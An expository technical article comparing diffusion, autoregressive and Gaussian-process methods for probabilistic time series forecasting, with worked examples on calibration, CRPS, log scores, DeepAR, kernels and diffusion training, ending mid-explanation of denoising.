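# Diffusion models for time series forecasting, compared with autoregressive and Gaussian-process forecasters

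## What is a probabilistic forecast, and how is it judged?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or daily hospital admissions. Forecasting predicts later values from earlier ones. A point forecast gives one number for each future moment, while a probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution. Diffusion models, which are among the newer ways to produce such a distribution, were first developed to generate images (Su, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting*). For forecasting, a neural network learns to remove noise from corrupted future values. The trained network then turns pure noise into one possible future, step by step, and repeated runs give many possible futures. Older methods include autoregressive models, which predict one value at a time and feed each prediction back in, and Gaussian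 processes, which treat past and future values as jointly Gaussian. Comparing these methods requires a way to score a whole distribution against the single outcome that follows.

Suppose a hospital has 90 free beds and a forecast of 80 admissions for tomorrow. The manager cannot tell from the number 80 alone whether to call in extra staff. If the forecast distribution is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4, the chance of more than 90 admissions is under 1%, but with a standard deviation of 15 it is about 25%. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) includes hospital capacity and the balancing of supply and demand on a power grid among the cases that need more than a single prediction.

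A forecaster takes observed past values, called the context, and predicts the next H steps, where H is the horizon. Su and colleagues describe the target as the distribution of the entire future given the context, p(y_1, …, y_H | context), which is called the joint predictive distribution. A marginal predictive distribution is the distribution of the value at a single step h, ignoring the other steps. A sample path is one complete future drawn from the joint distribution.

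The difference matters when a decision spans several steps. Suppose each of the next seven days has a 25% chance of more than 90 admissions. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one overfull day is about 87%. If either all seven days exceed 90 or none do, it is 25%. The seven marginal distributions are the same in both cases. With sample paths, the manager can estimate the weekly chance by counting the share of simulated weeks that contain an overfull day.

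### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. The usual aim in the field is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007).

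The simplest check on calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. If the forecast for the next value is Gaussian with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6, the central 90% interval runs from 0.21 to 2.19. If 0.6 is the true standard deviation, such intervals contain 90% of outcomes in the long run. If the forecaster states 0.2 instead, the "90%" intervals will contain about 42% of outcomes, and if the forecaster states 1.2, they will contain 99.9%. Coverage can be right at one level and wrong at another. Gneiting and colleagues found this in two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind energy centre in the US Pacific Northwest, where an autoregressive model's 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%.

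The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks calibration at all levels together. It is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. An outcome of 1.8 in the small example has a PIT of 0.84. If a forecaster is calibrated, its PIT values over many forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A hump in the middle of their histogram suggests distributions that are too wide, a U shape often suggests ones that are too narrow, and a slope suggests bias. For a forecaster that produces samples, the rank of the outcome among the samples can be used instead.

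Neither calibration nor sharpness is enough alone. A forecast that puts a tiny standard deviation around a wild guess is very sharp. Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show that a calibrated forecast can also be unhelpful. They drew a number μ, which can be thought of as the current state of the weather, from a standard normal distribution. They then drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the right distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Its 50% and 90% intervals covered 51.3% and 90.7% of outcomes, about as close to the stated levels as the ideal forecaster's 51.2% and 90.0%. But its 90% intervals were 4.65 wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, and it issued the same forecast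 for stormy and calm days, so it couldn't help anyone plan for a particular day.

Another forecaster in the simulation randomly shifted the ideal distribution up by half a unit, shifted it down by half a unit, or widened it. Every forecast was wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled over the long run, so the 50% and 90% prediction intervals covered 50.9% and 89.5% of outcomes and the PIT histogram looked flat. The sharpest forecaster that passes such a check is not necessarily the best one, either. Gneiting and colleagues constructed forecasts that meet the PIT condition exactly but have a smaller average variance than the true distributions.

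### The continuous ranked probability score

A scoring rule gives one number for a forecast and its outcome, and that number can reflect calibration and sharpness together. One of the most widely used for a single future value is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the stated probability of a value at or below x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the outcome y was in fact at or below x, and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the squared gap between the two over every threshold x. An equivalent form appears in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*:

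CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The second gives back half the average distance between two draws, which offsets part of the cost of stating a spread. A point forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. The score is in the units of the data, and lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery themselves use the opposite sign; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) records that most of the more recent literature treats scores as losses.)

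Suppose the outcome in the small example is 1.8. Three Gaussian forecasts with the same mean of 1.2 then compare as follows.

| Stated standard deviation | Mean distance from draw to outcome | Half the mean distance between draws | CRPS for outcome 1.8 | Long-run CRPS if the true standard deviation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.113 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.339 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
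| 1.2 | 1.075 | 0.677 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A point forecast of 1.2 would score 0.60, worse than all three. But a single outcome proves little, because if the value had been exactly 1.2, the narrowest forecast would have scored best, with 0.05 against 0.14 for the middle one. The last column is what matters, and the forecast with the true standard deviation scores best there.

A scoring rule is proper if, when outcomes come from some distribution, no forecast has a better average score than that distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse average score. CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Gneiting and Raftery consider a plausible penalty that is not proper, the average squared distance between draws from the forecast and the outcome. Under this penalty, a forecaster who believes the outcome has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6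 expects to score 0.72 for reporting that distribution, but only 0.36 for stating 1.2 as a certainty.

In the weather simulation, the ideal forecaster averaged a CRPS of 0.56, the randomly wrong one 0.61 and the climatological one 0.78. These scores differ even though the three forecasters could not be distinguished by coverage. Gneiting and Raftery stress that such a ranking holds only when all the forecasters are scored on the same cases, because some seasons and places are easier to predict than others.

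### From the formula to the published number

A diffusion forecaster produces sample paths but no formula for F. CRPS can be estimated from these samples using the expectation form above, but much of the forecasting literature uses a third form, built from quantiles. Let q be the forecast's quantile at level α, the value below which the forecast places probability α. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, is α(y − q) if the outcome y lies above q and (1 − α)(q − y) if it lies below. CRPS is twice the average of this loss over all α between 0 and 1.

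In practice, researchers average over a few levels. Kollovieh, Lienen and colleagues (2024), whose model in *Flow Matching with Gaussian Process Priors for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* is closely related to diffusion, follow earlier papers in drawing 100 samples and using the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. For the three forecasts in the table, averaging over these nine levels gives 0.52, 0.40 and 0.43 instead of 0.49, 0.36 and 0.40. All three values are slightly too high, but the ranking is the same.

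A score calculated from the nine quantiles between 10% and 90% ignores the tails of the forecast. Two forecasts that agree on those quantiles get the same score even if one gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and the other rules it out. The tails are the part of the distribution that matters to the hospital manager. Some recent evaluations add a separate measure for them. *DeepLévy* (2026), on highly volatile series, includes a CRPS integrated only below the forecast's 10th percentile and above its 90th. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) uses quantile levels up to 0.99, and *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) reports the loss at each level from 0.05 to 0.95 to show whether forecasts differ in the centre or in the tails. Where extremes are the main concern, the CRPS integral can also be weighted towards extreme values of the variable itself, which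 *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes as generally preferable to weighting by quantile level. Adding more extreme quantile levels also requires more samples, because only about one in 100 sample paths lies beyond the 99% quantile.

Quantile loss grows with the scale of the series, so a plain average over many series would mostly reflect the largest ones. *Zeus* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose forecasting model, gives the usual remedy, which is to sum the losses over time and divide by the sum of the absolute values of the series. GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, then divides the result by the score of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Papers report all of these numbers as CRPS.

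Scores on standardized and raw data are therefore not comparable. Standardizing a series means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a series varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a forecaster might have a CRPS of 3 in the original units. Dividing by the series' average absolute value gives 0.03. On the standardized series, the same forecasts have a CRPS of 0.3. Dividing that by the standardized series' average absolute value, which is about 0.8 if the values are roughly Gaussian, gives 0.38. A paper could report 3, 0.03, 0.3 or 0.38 for the same forecasts.

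### Several series at once, and the log score

CRPS scores the forecast of one number at a time, so averaging it over steps and series evaluates only the marginal distributions. Besher and colleagues point out that such scores cannot distinguish independent outcomes from perfectly correlated ones. In the hospital example, the forecast with an 87% chance of an overfull day and the one with a 25% chance would receive the same average CRPS.

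CRPS-sum is a common substitute when forecasting many series together. The evaluator sums the series at each time step, in both the sample paths and the data, computes the CRPS of the total, and averages over the horizon. The score depends on how the series move together, but errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the outcome. Like CRPS, it is proper, but it penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. For the outcome of 1.8, the forecasts with standard deviations of 0.6, 1.2 and 0.2 have log scores of 0.91, 1.23 and 3.81. Gneiting and colleagues regard CRPS as more robust because one outcome far out in the tail can dominate an average log score.

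Comparisons that include diffusion models rarely use the log score, because it requires a density. A Gaussian process has a closed-form density, as does an autoregressive model that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. A diffusion model produces samples instead, and its density at a given future is a sum over all the noisy paths the sampler could have taken to reach it, which must be approximated or computed numerically in a separate step. Estimating the density by smoothing the samples is unreliable because the score then depends on the amount of smoothing, and 100 samples are too few to estimate a density over a 24-step future reliably. CRPS needs only samples, which can also be drawn from any forecaster that has an explicit distribution.

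## How do autoregressive models and Gaussian processes forecast a distribution?

Either an autoregressive model or a Gaussian process can produce the forecast in the last section's example, where the next value has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6.

### One step at a time

Autoregressive models rely on the fact that the probability of a whole future always factors into next-step probabilities:

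p(y_1, …, y_H | context) = p(y_1 | context) × p(y_2 | y_1, context) × … × p(y_H | y_1, …, y_{H−1}, context)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution. The assumptions enter through the form of each factor.

In the simplest autoregressive model, AR(1), the next value is a fixed multiple of the last one plus Gaussian noise. Suppose the multiple is 0.8 and the noise has variance 0.36. In the long run, the series has mean 0 and variance 1, because 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1. If the last observed value is 1.5, the next one has mean 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and variance 0.36 (a standard deviation of 0.6). Two steps ahead, the mean is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and the variance is about 0.59, of which 0.36 comes from the new noise and 0.8² × 0.36 ≈ 0.23 from uncertainty about the first step. Many steps ahead, the last observed value has almost no effect, and the forecast is close to the long-run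 distribution.

The two future values also have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288, a correlation of 0.62, so a path that starts high tends to stay high. The same reasoning applies to a vector autoregression, in which each series depends linearly on past values of all the series. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, note that Gaussian noise then makes the entire future path jointly Gaussian. They also point out that such models grow quickly. With p series and L past steps there are p²L coefficients, or 240,000 for 100 series and 24 hourly lags.

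### DeepAR

*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) replaced the fixed multiple with a single recurrent neural network trained on a collection of related series, such as the sales of every product in a shop.

1. At each time step the network takes in the previous value, its own previous state and any known extra information, such as the day of the week. From these it computes a new state, a list of numbers that summarizes the history so far. The network uses LSTM cells, recurrent units with gates that control how much of the old state to keep.
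2. Small output layers turn the state into the parameters of a distribution for the next value. For real-valued data these are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and the function log(1 + eˣ) keeps the standard deviation positive. For counts, the output is a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + αμ² for mean μ and a second output α.
3. Training maximizes the log probability of the observed values, summed over time steps and series. This is the same as minimizing the log score one step at a time. The input at each step is always the true previous value.
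4. To forecast, the network first runs through the context. It then draws a value from the next-step distribution, takes that value in as if it were an observation, and repeats this until the end of the horizon. The result is one sample path, and further runs give more.

If a network had learned the AR(1) process exactly, it would output a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 after the last value of 1.5. The mean at the second step depends on the first draw, and is 1.44 after a draw of 1.8 but 0.4 after a draw of 0.5. Over many paths, the second values have a mean of 0.96 and a variance of 0.59, although the procedure never computes these numbers directly.

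A network shared across many series must handle very different scales, because some products sell a few units a year and others thousands a day. Salinas and colleagues divide each series by one plus its average over the context, then scale the output distribution back up. They also sample large series more often during training, since there are few of them and the network would otherwise fit them poorly. Sharing the network lets it forecast a new product with little or no history, using what it has learned from similar products.

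### How errors build up

Forecasts should become less certain further ahead, as they do in the AR(1) example, but feeding samples back can also magnify errors in the model. Suppose a forecaster has learned to multiply the previous value by 0.9 instead of 0.8, but has the right noise variance. One step ahead, it looks nearly calibrated, because its spread is correct and its mean is 1.35 instead of 1.2, an error of a quarter of a standard deviation. Ten steps ahead, its mean is 0.52 instead of 0.16, and its standard deviation is 1.29 instead of 0.99, which makes its intervals 30% too wide.

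A second possible cause is the difference between steps 3 and 4. The network receives only real histories during training but receives its own samples when forecasting, which may lead it into states that never occurred in training. Salinas and colleagues report that this mismatch is a severe problem in some language tasks, but they saw no harm from it in forecasting. In preliminary experiments, they also tried scheduled sampling, which feeds the network some of its own samples during training, but this slowed training and didn't significantly improve accuracy.

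### Richer output distributions

A Gaussian output is always symmetric with one peak. This limits the first step most. If the next value might be either very high or very low, a Gaussian can only cover both possibilities with one wide peak that also covers the values between them. Later steps can have other shapes because they mix Gaussians from many different paths. For example, a network might predict a mean of 2 after any value above 1.2 and a mean of −2 after any value below it. The second-step distribution then has two peaks, even though every next-step distribution is Gaussian.

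The limits are more serious with many series. A Gaussian for D series needs a covariance matrix with about D²/2 separate entries, and it can only describe how pairs of series rise and fall together. Rasul, Sheikh and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting via Conditioned Normalizing Flows*, kept the autoregressive loop and replaced the Gaussian output with a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function f that turns data into standard Gaussian noise z. Running it backwards turns noise into data, and the density of a data point follows from the change-of-variables formula:

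p(y) = p(z) × |det(∂f/∂y)|, where z = f(y)

The determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes space around y. For the next value in the small example, f(y) = (y − 1.2)/0.6, so the determinant is the slope, 1/0.6. An outcome of 1.8 gives z = 1, where the standard Gaussian density is 0.242, so the density of the outcome is 0.242/0.6 = 0.40. Its negative logarithm is 0.91, the log score in the last section.

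A more flexible flow stacks many layers whose determinants are easy to compute. In Real NVP, each layer leaves one group of series unchanged, multiplies the others by exp(s) and adds t. Neural networks compute s and t from the unchanged series. The layer is easy to invert because the inputs to those networks are still available afterwards, and its log determinant is the sum of the s values. The next layer swaps the two groups. To condition the forecast on the past, Rasul and colleagues append the state of a recurrent network or a Transformer to the inputs of s and t.

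With such layers, the spread of one series can depend on the level of another, which no covariance matrix can express. With only one series, s and t have no other series to depend on, so a Real NVP layer only shifts and scales, and the next-step distribution is Gaussian again. Rasul and colleagues also use masked autoregressive flows, in which each series depends on all those before it in a fixed order. These generalize Real NVP, but sampling has to go through the series one by one.

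Training still maximizes the log probability. Unlike a diffusion model, the flow gives an exact density, but this requires every layer to be invertible.

### All steps at once

Direct forecasters output a forecast for every step of the horizon in one run of the network. They don't feed samples back in, so a poor forecast for step 1 does not become an input to step 2. *Learning to Forget* (Tóth, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) uses one such model as a baseline, MQ-CNN, a convolutional network that outputs quantiles and trains on the quantile loss. *DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) describes another, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which combines the same loss with attention. Neither model has to assume that the forecast distribution is Gaussian or belongs to any other parametric family.

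A quantile forecaster outputs a set of marginal distributions, with no sample paths. In the AR(1) example, a perfect quantile forecaster would give 90% quantiles of 1.97 for the first step and 1.94 for the second. These numbers do not determine the 90% quantile of the two-step total, which is 3.74 and depends on the correlation of 0.62 between the steps. Adding the two quantiles gives 3.91. Treating the steps as independent gives 3.41, which the total exceeds 16% of the time instead of 10%. Quantile forecasts also have no density of their own, so Wood and colleagues exclude them from their log score comparison.

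A direct forecaster can also output a density. *TimeGMM* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of Gaussians, which can have several peaks, and computes its parameters in a single pass.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process models the series as an unknown function of time, f(t), whose values at any set of times are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel κ(t, t′). Each observation is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Past and future observations are therefore jointly Gaussian, and the forecast is the distribution of the future observations conditional on the past ones.

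Let y be the list of n observed values, with their long-run mean subtracted. Write K for the matrix of kernel values between pairs of past times, K_* for those between past and future times, and K_** for those between pairs of future times. The forecast, as Kitagawa (2026), in *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series*, sets it out, is a Gaussian with

mean = K_*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_** + σ²I − K_*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ K_*

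The mean of a Gaussian process forecast is a weighted sum of past values. Its covariance is the prior covariance minus the part explained by the observed data. Because this covariance covers all future times jointly, whole sample paths can be drawn from one multivariate Gaussian without feeding sampled values back into the model.

The times need not be evenly spaced. *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2026) gives an example with observations at times 0, 1 and 2.5 and an unknown value at time 2. With a kernel of exp(−(t − t′)²), the observations get weights of −0.10, 0.33 and 0.74, and the variance of the unknown value falls from 1 to 0.30. Forecasting uses the same formula, with the unknown times after the observed ones.

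### The same forecast from both

The exponential kernel, κ(t, t′) = exp(−|t − t′|/ℓ), defines what physicists call the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, trace to a model of the velocity of a particle in Brownian motion. Choose the length scale ℓ to be about 4.48 steps, so that values one step apart have a covariance of 0.8. Values two steps apart then have a covariance of 0.64. With a variance of 1, no observation noise and a last value of 1.5, the formulas give:

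| | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96 |
| Variance | 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 | 1 − 0.64² = 0.59 |

The covariance between the two steps is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.288. The joint forecast is the same as the AR(1) model's.

This calculation used only the last value, but adding earlier ones doesn't change the forecast. If the context also includes the value before last, the formula gives the last value a weight of 0.8 and the earlier one a weight of exactly 0. *An Ensemble Information Filter* (2025) shows why by writing out the covariance matrix of an AR(1) process and its inverse. Every pair of times has a non-zero covariance, but the inverse is non-zero only on the diagonal and right beside it, because each value depends directly only on its neighbours.

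An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which is a Gaussian process with an exponential kernel, follows an AR(1) model when sampled at equal intervals, as *Modeling stationary data by a class of generalised Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2012) shows. *Expressive Mortality Models through Gaussian Process Kernels* (2023) gives a kernel that corresponds to an autoregression on the last two values. An AR(1) model that multiplies the last value by a negative number, which makes the series alternate, has no Ornstein-Uhlenbeck counterpart, because the exponential kernel is always positive. Unlike the AR(1) model, the Gaussian process can forecast half a step ahead, where its mean is 1.34 and its variance is 0.20. DeepAR has no Gaussian-process equivalent, since its mean and standard deviation can be any function of the history that the network can learn.

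### What the kernel assumes

Another common kernel, the squared exponential, is exp(−(t − t′)²/2ℓ²). If ℓ is again chosen to make the covariance one step apart 0.8, the mean forecast for the next value is 1.31 times the last value minus 0.64 times the one before it. If the series rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the mean forecast is 1.33, and if it fell from 2.0 to 1.5, the mean is 0.69. The exponential kernel gives 1.2 in both cases. The squared exponential assumes a very smooth function, so the recent slope helps predict the next value, and the forecast has a smaller standard deviation of 0.46. If the real series is rough, that standard deviation is too small. Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein, who argued that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes. He recommended the Matérn family, which has a parameter for smoothness and includes the exponential kernel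 as its roughest common member.

The kernel also determines the forecast far ahead. Values five steps apart have a correlation of 0.33 under the exponential kernel and 0.004 under this squared exponential, so the squared exponential forecast has almost returned to the long-run mean by then. Waxman and colleagues show the same quick return for squared exponential and Matérn kernels, while a kernel designed for repeating patterns continues them beyond the data. Adding or multiplying kernels can build in such structure. Kitagawa models a seasonal economic series with the sum of a linear kernel for the trend, a squared exponential for smooth local variation and a periodic kernel for the season. Multiplying a periodic kernel by a squared exponential gives a cycle that changes slowly over time.

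The observed values y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the covariance, which matters a good deal for calibration. If the last value had been 15 instead of 1.5, the AR(1) example would give a mean of 12 but the same standard deviation of 0.6. Likewise, a Gaussian process with fixed kernel settings gives intervals that are as wide after a turbulent week as after a calm one. DeepAR computes its standard deviation from the history, so it can widen its forecasts when recent values have been volatile.

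With Gaussian noise, the forecast is also always Gaussian. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Short-Term Atmospheric Seeing Forecasting* (2026), on the blurring of telescope images by the air, treats a Gaussian process with an exponential kernel as a baseline for deep learning methods because of this assumption and the amount of computation required. Other noise distributions are possible, but they require approximations because the exact formulas no longer apply.

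### Making them cheaper and more flexible

Solving the equations with an n × n matrix takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². One year of hourly data has 8,760 values, so the matrix has 77 million entries, and ten years would take a thousand times as long as one. Waxman and colleagues explain that many common kernels, including the exponential, have an equivalent form in which a short state vector carries all the information from the past. A Kalman filter can then update the forecast without approximation as each observation arrives, and the total computation grows only in proportion to n.

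The most common general remedy is to use inducing points. The model summarizes the data by the function's values at M chosen inputs, with M much smaller than n, and assumes that the past affects the future only through these values. A sparse variational Gaussian process (SVGP) learns a Gaussian distribution over them by maximizing a lower bound on the log probability of the data. It can train on small random batches, so the amount of computation depends on M³ instead of n³. With 500 inducing points, M³ is about 5,000 times smaller than n³ for the year of hourly data.

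When there are many series, a Gaussian process can take a window of past values as input instead of the time. It then learns to map any window to a forecast, as DeepAR does. Tóth and colleagues use an SVGP of this kind as a baseline. A standard kernel compares two windows value by value, so it can treat a pattern and the same pattern shifted by a few hours as unrelated. A deep kernel first passes each window through a neural network and then compares the outputs, so the model learns from the data which windows are similar.

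Tóth and colleagues' own model instead compares histories using the signature, a set of features that describes a path through the order and size of its movements. The first level is the total change in each input. The second level sums products of pairs of changes in time order, which captures, for example, whether one input tended to move before another. Higher levels do the same for longer sequences of changes.

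The signature adds up changes since the start of the series without discounting older ones, which is a drawback in forecasting. The model therefore multiplies each past change by a decay factor once for every step since it occurred. With a factor of 0.9, a change 50 steps ago counts for about 0.5% of its original size at the first level. Training sets a separate factor for each feature, so some features can depend mostly on recent changes while others reflect a longer history.

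Two further techniques make the model fast. First, it approximates the kernel with random cosine functions, which turns the Gaussian process into a linear regression on a fixed number of features, with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Second, it computes the features at each time step from those at the previous step, as a recurrent network does. Tóth and colleagues report processing a series of 10,000 steps in about a hundredth of a second. The output is a joint Gaussian over time steps, which they note may not suit heavy-tailed data.

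### Gaussian processes inside neural forecasters

*High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches to forecast thousands of series together. Its GP-copula model is autoregressive in time. A recurrent network runs along each series, with parameters shared across the series, and at each time step the states of all the networks determine one Gaussian across the series. The recurrent networks model dependence over time, and the Gaussian process models how the series move together at each step.

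Real series are rarely Gaussian, so the model first transforms each one. It ranks each value among 100 past values of the same series and replaces it with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile. A value at the 84th percentile becomes 1.0, whatever the units of the series. After sampling, the model reverses the transformation. The transformation handles skewed series and differences in scale, but it assumes that the distribution of each series stays the same over time, which isn't true of a series with a trend.

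The covariance matrix has the form D + VVᵀ, where D is diagonal and V has only 10 columns in the paper's experiments. For the 1,214 New York locations in its taxi data, this form needs 13,354 numbers, while a full covariance matrix would have about 737,000 separate entries. Since each series contributes its own row of V, the model can train on random subsets of 20 series and still produce a joint forecast for all the series.

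*DeRegiME*, from May 2026, is a more recent combination that addresses the constant noise and single kernel of standard Gaussian-process regression. A neural network uses the context to produce a mean forecast for every step of the horizon, and a sparse Gaussian process with deep kernels models the remaining error. The network also assigns each forecast step a set of weights over several regimes, such as calm and turbulent. Each regime has its own kernel and its own Student-t noise distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a Gaussian. Two forecast steps share information through the Gaussian process only to the extent that they belong to the same regimes.

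The regimes appear to matter, since the average CRPS over ten datasets rose by 24% when Wood and colleagues replaced the mixture of kernels with a single one. However, the model is trained and scored on the marginal distribution of each step and series, so its published results cover marginal forecasts, not sample paths. Wood and colleagues did not compare it with diffusion forecasters.

### Uncertainty about the function and noise in the observations

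The covariance formula for a Gaussian process has two parts, the uncertainty about the function and the noise variance σ². If each measurement in the AR(1) example had an added error with variance 0.1, and only the last measurement, 1.5, were available, the mean forecast would fall to 1.09, because part of the 1.5 may be error. The variance of the function one step ahead would be 0.42, and the variance of the next measurement would be 0.52. If the measurement before the last were also available, it would have a weight of 0.11 instead of 0, because it helps to separate signal from error.

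How the forecast variance divides into noise and uncertainty about the function depends on how the model is set up. Without measurement error, the whole variance of 0.36 is uncertainty about the function in the Gaussian process, but noise in the AR(1) model. The forecasts are identical, and no amount of past data would reduce the 0.36. The distinction is more informative when the function is a rule from contexts to forecasts. Uncertainty about the rule shrinks with more training data and is larger for contexts unlike any in the training set, while noise remains even if the rule is known perfectly.

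DeepAR learns a single set of network weights and forecasts as if they were correct, so its predicted distribution accounts for noise in the data but not for uncertainty about the weights. When the context is unlike the training data, nothing in the method ensures that the predicted standard deviation increases.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty about the function | Observation noise |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) with fixed coefficients | No | Gaussian, constant |
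| DeepAR | No | Chosen family, varies with the history |
| Recurrent network with a flow | No | Flexible across series, varies with the history |
| MQ-CNN, TFT | No | Implied by the quantiles |
| Exact Gaussian process, SVGP, deep kernel | Yes | Usually Gaussian and constant |
| GP-copula | No | Correlated across series, varies with the history |
| Signature Gaussian process | Yes | Gaussian, constant |
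| DeRegiME | Yes, for the error of the mean forecast | Student-t mixture, varies with context and step |

Despite its name, the GP-copula model does not represent uncertainty about the forecasting function, because its Gaussian process models the joint noise of the series and its network weights are point estimates.

Forecasters usually choose the kernel's length scale and variances by maximum likelihood and then treat them as known, so the stated variance of even a full Gaussian process leaves out the risk that these settings predict poorly. In Kitagawa's example, settings fitted to 50 of 200 measurements of a ship's roll gave the other 150 measurements a log density of −98.8, while settings chosen on those 150 gave 58.9. Kitagawa says the second number is not a fair test, but the gap shows that settings that fit the training data well can still give a poor predictive distribution.

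Approximate training can also distort the split between noise and uncertainty about the function. Tóth and colleagues point out that the usual SVGP objective penalizes uncertainty about the function but doesn't reward it for accounting for errors. For a forecast with mean 1.2 and total variance 0.36, and an outcome of 1.8, the part of the objective that measures fit is −0.91 if all the variance is noise. If half the variance is uncertainty about the function, the value drops to −1.56, even though the forecast is the same. Training therefore favors attributing errors to constant noise, and the model's intervals vary too little between familiar and unfamiliar contexts.

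Tóth and colleagues instead score the total predictive variance, which gives −0.91 in both cases. Under this objective, a model can make up for a poor mean by widening its forecasts, so they add a penalty on the function's variance. They also correct the width of the forecasts after training. For each test series, they multiply the standard deviations of every Gaussian-process model, their own and the baselines, by a factor between 0.1 and 2, chosen by CRPS on the observed part of the series.

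## How does a diffusion model learn a distribution and draw forecasts from it?

A diffusion model forecasts by turning noise into samples of the next value. Unlike DeepAR or a Gaussian process, it has no formula for that value's distribution. A network called the denoiser removes the noise, and it learns to do so from real future values with known amounts of noise added.

### Adding noise

The noising half of the model, or forward process, usually has nothing to train. At each diffusion step it shrinks the current value slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

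y_k = √(1 − β_k) · y_{k−1} + √β_k · ε_k

Here y_0 is the observed future value y, β_k is a small number fixed in advance, and ε_k is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, point out that this is a first-order autoregressive process. It is the AR(1) model of the last section, with diffusion steps in place of time steps. The multiple of 0.8 and noise variance of 0.36 used there correspond to one very large diffusion step, with β_k = 0.36. As in that example, data with a variance of 1 keep that variance.

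Many small steps combine into one formula, because sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian:

y_k = √a_k · y + √(1 − a_k) · ε

The signal share a_k is the product of the factors 1 − β up to step k, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k increases. Training can generate data at any noise level directly, without simulating the earlier steps. For a whole horizon, y is a list of H values, and each value gets independent noise.

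The standard recipe comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM; Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which applied it to images. It uses 1,000 steps, with β_k rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. Only about 0.004% of the signal variance remains at the end, so the endpoint is practically a standard Gaussian, whatever the data were. Turner and colleagues note that small steps are easier to reverse but erase less of the signal. With the same range of β_k and only 100 steps, 36% of the signal variance would remain, so a shorter chain needs larger steps.

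The formula also assumes data on a standard scale. After the 1,000 steps used by Ho and colleagues, a raw demand of 300 megawatts would still contribute 1.9 to the noised value, so sampling from a standard Gaussian would begin in the wrong place. Forecasters therefore rescale each series first.

### Predicting the noise

One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a context and the future that followed it, y.
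2. Draw a diffusion step k at random, and draw standard Gaussian noise ε.
3. Compute the noisy future y_k from the formula above.
4. Give the denoiser y_k, k and the context, and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to ε.

The loss is the squared error of the noise estimate, averaged over all these random choices:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(y_k, k, context)‖²

The subscript θ stands for the network's weights. One network handles all the noise levels, and what it learns at one level helps at the neighbouring ones.

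In the running example, the next value has mean 1.2 and variance 0.36. Suppose a_k = 0.5 and the noisy value is 1.5. A future value of 1.8 with noise of 0.32 would give this result, but so would a value of 0.9 with noise of 1.22. The denoiser's inputs don't determine which pair occurred, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.68, the average noise given those inputs.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean value, because the two must combine to give y_k:

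ŷ = (y_k − √(1 − a_k) · ε̂) / √a_k

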